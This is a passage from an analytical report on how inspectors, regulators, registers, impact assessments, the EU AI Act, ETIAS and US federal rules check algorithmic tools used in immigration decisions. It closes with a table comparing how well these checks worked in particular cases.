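Inspectors can also return to a system they have already examined, which judges rarely do. Neal's inspectors criticised one of the secret risk profiles in the replacement system, but by the time of Tuckett's inspection there were more than 200 such profiles for visitors. The criticism had evidently not persuaded the department to rely on them less.

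Ministers control when the public can read the inspector's reports. The inspector sends each report to the Home Secretary, who lays it before Parliament and can remove passages on grounds such as national security. The government dismissed Neal, who had complained about long delays, in February 2024 after a dispute over information given to a newspaper. The Home Office published 13 overdue reports later that month. Delay matters more for software than for most subjects, because the department may be using a different version by the time a report appears.

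### Data protection regulators

Britain's data protection regulator, the ICO, can order a department to change how it uses personal data or to stop using it. But the ICO judges whether the use is lawful, and a lawful use can still involve an inaccurate tool or an unfair decision.

In August 2022, Privacy International complained about a pilot in which the Home Office put GPS tags on people on immigration bail. The Information Commissioner's Office found that the department had not properly assessed the intrusion into their privacy, and issued an order about the tagging in March 2024, after the pilot had ended. The order may restrain later schemes, but it could not undo the months people had already spent wearing the tags.

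The ICO was less exacting in the freedom-of-information dispute about IPIC, where it relied partly on the instructions in the user guides. In August 2025, Privacy International filed a complaint asking the ICO to examine IPIC under data protection law, where evidence of what staff actually do should count for more.

### Britain's register of algorithms

Under Britain's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies fill in a form about each tool that significantly influences decisions about people or deals directly with the public. The form covers the tool's purpose, its data, the role of human staff and the known risks. The government introduced the standard in 2021 and made it compulsory for central departments in 2024. The obligation comes from government policy, not an Act of Parliament, so an applicant has no obvious way to enforce it. Departments were slow to comply. None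 had added a record under the new rule by late November 2024, and the first batch followed in December.

A department can also leave out of a tool's published record anything it could withhold under freedom-of-information law. The ICO has accepted that the Home Office may keep IPIC's filters secret under that law, so the Home Office could publish a record of IPIC without mentioning the filters.

The man who asked about IPIC could have learned from even a short entry in the register which decisions to ask about. But an entry doesn't show what a tool did with one person's file, and it can't include an error rate that the department has never measured. No immigration tool is known to have been changed or withdrawn because of an entry.

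### Canada's compulsory impact assessments

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making goes further, requiring federal departments to complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they put a system into use. Staff answer roughly a hundred multiple-choice questions on topics such as the people affected, the data, and how easily someone could reverse a wrong decision. Some answers add to a risk score, while others earn points for safeguards, such as consulting experts or testing the data for bias.

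The risk score, as a percentage of the maximum, sets the impact level:

| Level | Score | Expected effect of decisions | Main requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | up to 25% | Little, and easily reversed | Basic explanation of how the system works |
| II | 26% to 50% | Moderate, probably reversible | Published review by at least one expert |
| III | 51% to 75% | High, hard to reverse | As for Level II, plus a human final decision and approval by the department's top official |
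| IV | over 75% | Very high, irreversible | Human final decision, wider expert review and approval by the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

A department can lower a system's level by reporting enough safeguards. If it earns at least 80% of the available safeguard points, the questionnaire cuts the system's risk score by 15%. A visa tool that scored 54%, in Level III, would fall to about 46%, in Level II. The directive would then no longer require a human to make the final decision or the department's top official to approve the system, although the software and the people it affects are the same. Rewarding safeguards makes sense, but here good answers about some safeguards can remove the obligation to provide others.

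The department fills in the questionnaire itself. At Level II and above, an expert must review the system, and the department must publish the review or a summary. The expert can advise but cannot veto the system. IRCC placed its triage of visitor visa applications in Level II. It has promised that an officer will make any refusal, which is stricter than Level II requires.

No public record shows that an assessment stopped a Canadian immigration tool or clearly forced a change to one. This is weaker evidence that assessments fail than it may seem, because a department that abandons a tool halfway through the questionnaire has nothing to publish, and staff may quietly improve a design to get a better score. For example, IRCC keeps the results of its fraud-pattern tool away from the officers who decide applications, but outsiders can't tell whether it did so because of the assessment or had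 already decided to.

The questionnaire's more serious weakness is that a department can complete it without finding out whether officers refuse more of the people whom a model did not approve. Extra refusals of this kind were the most plausible harm from IRCC's triage.

### Which migration tools the EU treats as high-risk

The European Union's AI Act classifies a tool mainly by what officials use it for. The European Commission lists four categories of high-risk tools in migration: lie detectors and similar tools, those that assess the risk a person poses, those that help officials examine applications, and those that detect or identify people.

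The European Commission's *Migration, asylum and border control management* gives examples of high-risk software. One is software that ranks visa applicants by predicted risk of overstaying. Another is software that infers a region of origin from recorded speech, if officials use the result when they reason about a claim. Germany's DIAS fits the second description. BAMF usually argues that the result only guides the interview, but this would probably not help it here, because the Commission's example includes outputs that help an examiner decide what to investigate further.

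An agency can still escape the rules if its tool performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task. The Commission counts neutral interview summaries as such tasks, as long as the software doesn't add to what the applicant said, assess credibility or connect the statements to the law. Britain is outside the EU, but its summary tool shows why these conditions are difficult to apply. In the invented asylum case, a summary that wrongly placed the man at his brother's house would break the condition about added material, but one that left out the police visit in July would not obviously break any of the listed conditions. His lawyer could still argue that a summary without the decisive fact isn't neutral.

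Software can sort files for administrative handling by public, objective criteria without being high-risk, but it becomes high-risk if it determines which procedure an applicant goes through or produces a risk flag.

The Act also covers only artificial intelligence, which the Commission says does not include a simple engine that applies fixed rules. But agencies cannot avoid the Act just by splitting a tool in two. If AI works out which groups overstay most and a simple rules engine then flags individual travellers, the Commission treats the combination as high-risk. The Act might also cover a European copy of Canada's triage, in which machine learning produces fixed "if-then" rules. It probably would not cover a score that officials wrote entirely by hand, like ICE's detention score, which is among the tools with the best evidence of changing what officers decide.

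### What human oversight has to include

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the company or agency that provides a high-risk tool must design it so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must enable reviewers to understand the tool's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias.

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that last duty is the first rule in EU law to name a cognitive bias. They doubt that it assigns responsibility correctly. The awareness duty falls on providers, but over-reliance also depends on working conditions, which the organisation using the tool controls. That organisation must assign competent people to oversee the tool, but Article 14 does not make it responsible for their awareness of the bias.

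If an agency buys a risk score from a company, the company might satisfy the duty with a clear warning on the screen and a chapter in the manual. But if the agency then gives each officer three minutes per file, the officer may be aware of automation bias and still have no time to do anything about it.

Enforcement would also be hard. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that proving an officer relied too much on a tool usually requires knowing what the right decision would have been, which is seldom possible in asylum cases. They propose that technical standards refer to current research on how people work with AI. A standard could, for instance, require trials with planted errors. The Act does not mention selective adherence, and a general warning about machines does not address it.

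The July 2026 amendments to the Act allow agencies that use high-risk tools to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, though the new provision does not require them to look for bias. But the amendments also weakened a general duty on training. Organisations previously had to ensure that staff had a sufficient understanding of AI, and now they need only take measures to support it.

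### Exemptions and a register the public cannot read

When a tool identifies someone remotely by face or another biometric feature, two competent people must normally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can lift this requirement for migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

The register's secrecy affects far more tools. Providers of high-risk systems and public bodies that use them must register in an EU database, most of which the public can read. According to the European Commission's *Article 49* page, migration tools go into a closed section that only the Commission and certain national authorities can see. Providers who claim their migration tool is exempt from the high-risk rules also register there, so a refugee lawyer could not look up which agencies have claimed the exemption for tools that summarize interviews.

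Even the officials with access get a reduced entry, which omits both the description of the tool's inputs and logic and the agency's summary of its fundamental rights assessment. According to the European Commission's *Annex 8* page, providers also do not submit the instructions for use. National bodies that enforce equality and other fundamental rights can request documents through the market surveillance authority, the regulator that enforces the Act. This gives outsiders an indirect route to these documents, provided one of these bodies already has a reason to request them.

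Jones and Lanneau (2025) argue in *Automating Authority*, published by the civil liberties group Statewatch, that such secrecy increases impunity. Disclosing that an asylum office uses dialect software seems unlikely to help smugglers, and BAMF has discussed its own dialect software openly for years.

Under the Act, organisations that use a high-risk tool to make or assist decisions about people must tell those people that they are subject to it. Canadian and British applicants mostly lack this guarantee. The duty could matter more than the register, but it has not yet taken effect.

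### When the duties start

Most of the high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force six days earlier postponed them. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the rules for migration tools and the other uses in the same annex now apply from 2 December 2027.

The reasons were partly practical. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) cites late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published only one of the harmonised standards, on quality management.

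A high-risk system already in use when the rules start is generally covered only if its design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. BAMF introduced DIAS in 2017. Unless it significantly changes the software's design, it could run it for 13 years before these duties apply.

The postponement lists the sections of the Act that classify high-risk tools and set out most of the duties, but not the section on registration. If the text is taken literally, agencies may already have to register tools under a classification that does not apply until December 2027.

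### The travel authorisation system

Under the EU's planned European Travel Information and Authorisation System (ETIAS), people who can visit most of Europe without a visa will have to apply online for permission to travel. Software will check their answers against police and migration databases and against screening rules built from risk indicators. The indicators can combine age range, sex, nationality, place of residence, education and type of job.

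Suppose officials find that young restaurant workers from a particular city overstay unusually often. A 24-year-old waiter from that city applies and matches the indicator. The system will send his application to an officer in one of the member states rather than approve or refuse it automatically. The officer must assess him individually and may not refuse him just because he matched. Most other applicants should receive permission within minutes, without an officer's review.

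The law has real safeguards, since officials may not base the indicators on race, religion or political opinion, and refused applicants can appeal. The indicators can also draw on recorded overstays, which are better evidence than the Home Office had for its visa profiles. But they can also draw on past refusals of entry and of travel authorisations, so the feedback problem that JCWI raised about the British visa ratings could return on a larger scale. The officer handling the waiter's case will also know that the software stopped it.

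If AI produces the indicators or the flags, the system closely resembles one of the Commission's high-risk examples. AI components of large EU databases have until 31 December 2030 to comply with the Act, but only if they enter service before 2 August 2027, and the Act's outright bans apply to them regardless. This rule, quoted in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, is narrower than the total exemption until 2030 that Jones and Lanneau describe.

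That cut-off has become important because the launch keeps being delayed. The EU had planned to start ETIAS in late 2026 but postponed it indefinitely in August, after technical failures in the Entry/Exit System, which records border crossings (Corry, 2026, *European Union postpones ETIAS launch indefinitely*). By mid-October, ETIAS still had no launch date and its application site had not opened (Corry, 2026, *ETIAS launch delayed again as border control warns of scam sites*). If the AI components enter service after 2 August 2027, they lose the extra time and must meet the high-risk rules from December 2027. The EU could avoid this by putting the components into service before it opens the system to travellers, if that counts under the Act.

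Accuracy also depends on the Entry/Exit System, which will supply the overstay figures. If the system fails to record that a group of travellers left, the screening rules could treat visitors who left on time as evidence of risk.

### The American rules for high-impact AI

In April 2025, the White House budget office issued a memorandum that sets extra rules for US federal agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for a decision with legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Agencies must test such a tool before using it, assess its impact, monitor it, train its operators, and provide human oversight and a way to appeal. They had until April 2026 to comply or stop using the tool, although an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers.

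The memorandum's benefit to immigrants is limited. An agency that insists its officers make the decisions can argue that a tool is not a principal basis for them. The memorandum also excludes software whose behaviour follows only from rules that people wrote, so it seems to leave out ICE's detention score. Because the memorandum is only guidance, a later administration can replace it as easily as the Trump administration replaced Biden's.

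Agencies must also publish a yearly inventory of their AI. The Department of Homeland Security's inventory, released in January 2026, lists more than 200 uses. ICE's entries include software that summarises and translates tips from the public, and Mobile Fortify, a face recognition app that agents use to identify people they stop. ICE classed the app as high-impact and already in use, but reported that it was still working on the impact assessment and the monitoring. The deadline was more than two months away, so this was not necessarily a breach. Still, agents had been using the app since May 2025, and a mistaken match can lead to an arrest.

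The inventory revealed a gap that people outside the department might not otherwise have noticed. It did not give error rates or show whether agents had wrongly detained anyone, and listing an assessment as unfinished does not by itself require anyone to switch the tool off.

### How the checks compare

The table sets these mechanisms beside lawsuits, an agency's own sampling and review by officers.

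| Check and case | Fault revealed | Change made | Time taken | Did it last? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection: British visa ratings | Ratings might steer decisions | Tool stayed in use | No withdrawal for three years | No lasting change to assess |
| Threatened lawsuit: British visa ratings | Refusals counted against nationalities | Tool withdrawn, August 2020 | Five years after introduction | A nationality list returned in October 2021 |
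| Lawsuit: ICE detention in New York | Probable policy of refusing release | Court ordered a stop, March 2020 | Almost three years after the 2017 edit | Detainees' side alleged a return in 2025 |
| Lawsuit: German phone searches | Searches made before trying milder means | Routine searches at registration ruled unlawful, 2023 | Almost six years after they began | Parliament allowed earlier copying in 2024 |
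| Regulator: British GPS pilot | Poor assessment of privacy risks | Order to revise policies, 2024 | About 19 months after the complaint | Warning covers future use |
| Register: British tools | None known in immigration | None known | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| Impact assessment: Canadian visa triage | None made public | None traceable | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| EU AI Act: German dialect software | None yet | None yet | Duties may start only in 2030 | Too early |
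| US inventory: ICE face recognition | Assessment unfinished during use | None reported in the inventory | About eight months after use began | Unknown |
| Internal sampling: British asylum summaries | 45 of 203 failed the first check | No suspension by mid-October 2026 | Within about three months of launch | Not applicable |
| Officer review: ICE detention score | Officers rejected a quarter of recommendations | ICE rewrote the rules to suit them | About a year | Rewritten again in 2015 and 2017 |

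Lawsuits produced the clearest changes, but they were slow, and in each case the agency or legislature later reversed part of the change. These cases became well known because someone sued, so they are weak evidence of how often litigation works. The British visa case suggests that the checks depend on one another. Campaigners could use figures that an inspector had collected, and their lawsuit carried the threat of a court order, which the inspector lacked.

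Internal sampling found a fault fastest because the Home Office had both the transcripts and the summaries. But no rule required the department to act on a bad result. A failure rate fixed in advance, above which the department had to stop using the tool, would have been such a rule.

Officer review is the worst of these checks, judged by what it changed. ICE's officers got their tool altered quickly, but only to suit their own habits.

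### Withdrawing a tool does not correct old decisions

The Home Office's decision to drop the visa ratings in August 2020 helped future applicants, but the published terms of the suspension did not reopen earlier refusals. In two months of 2017, officers at Croydon alone had refused about 3,300 red-rated visitor applications. Many of those refusals were probably right, and nobody can tell which ones the rating caused. Anyone who had been wrongly refused still had to apply and pay again, with the old refusal on record.

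Individual victories, by contrast, can help an applicant without changing the system. Mehrara, Ilyas and Adé each got IRCC to look at their applications again, but the department did not have to change its software. In the English test cases, a change in policy did not resolve the individual cases. Years after the Home Office had stopped accepting ETS's tests, people flagged by the voice matching were still trying to clear their names one at a time, some from abroad.

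To correct past decisions, an agency would have to find everyone whose case a faulty tool was used on, tell them, and review their files again for free. It can do this only if it has kept the tool's outputs. IRCC was deleting Chinook's working material every day. The EU AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk tools to keep the automatic logs for at least six months, unless another law sets a different period, but most of the faults in the table took years to become known.
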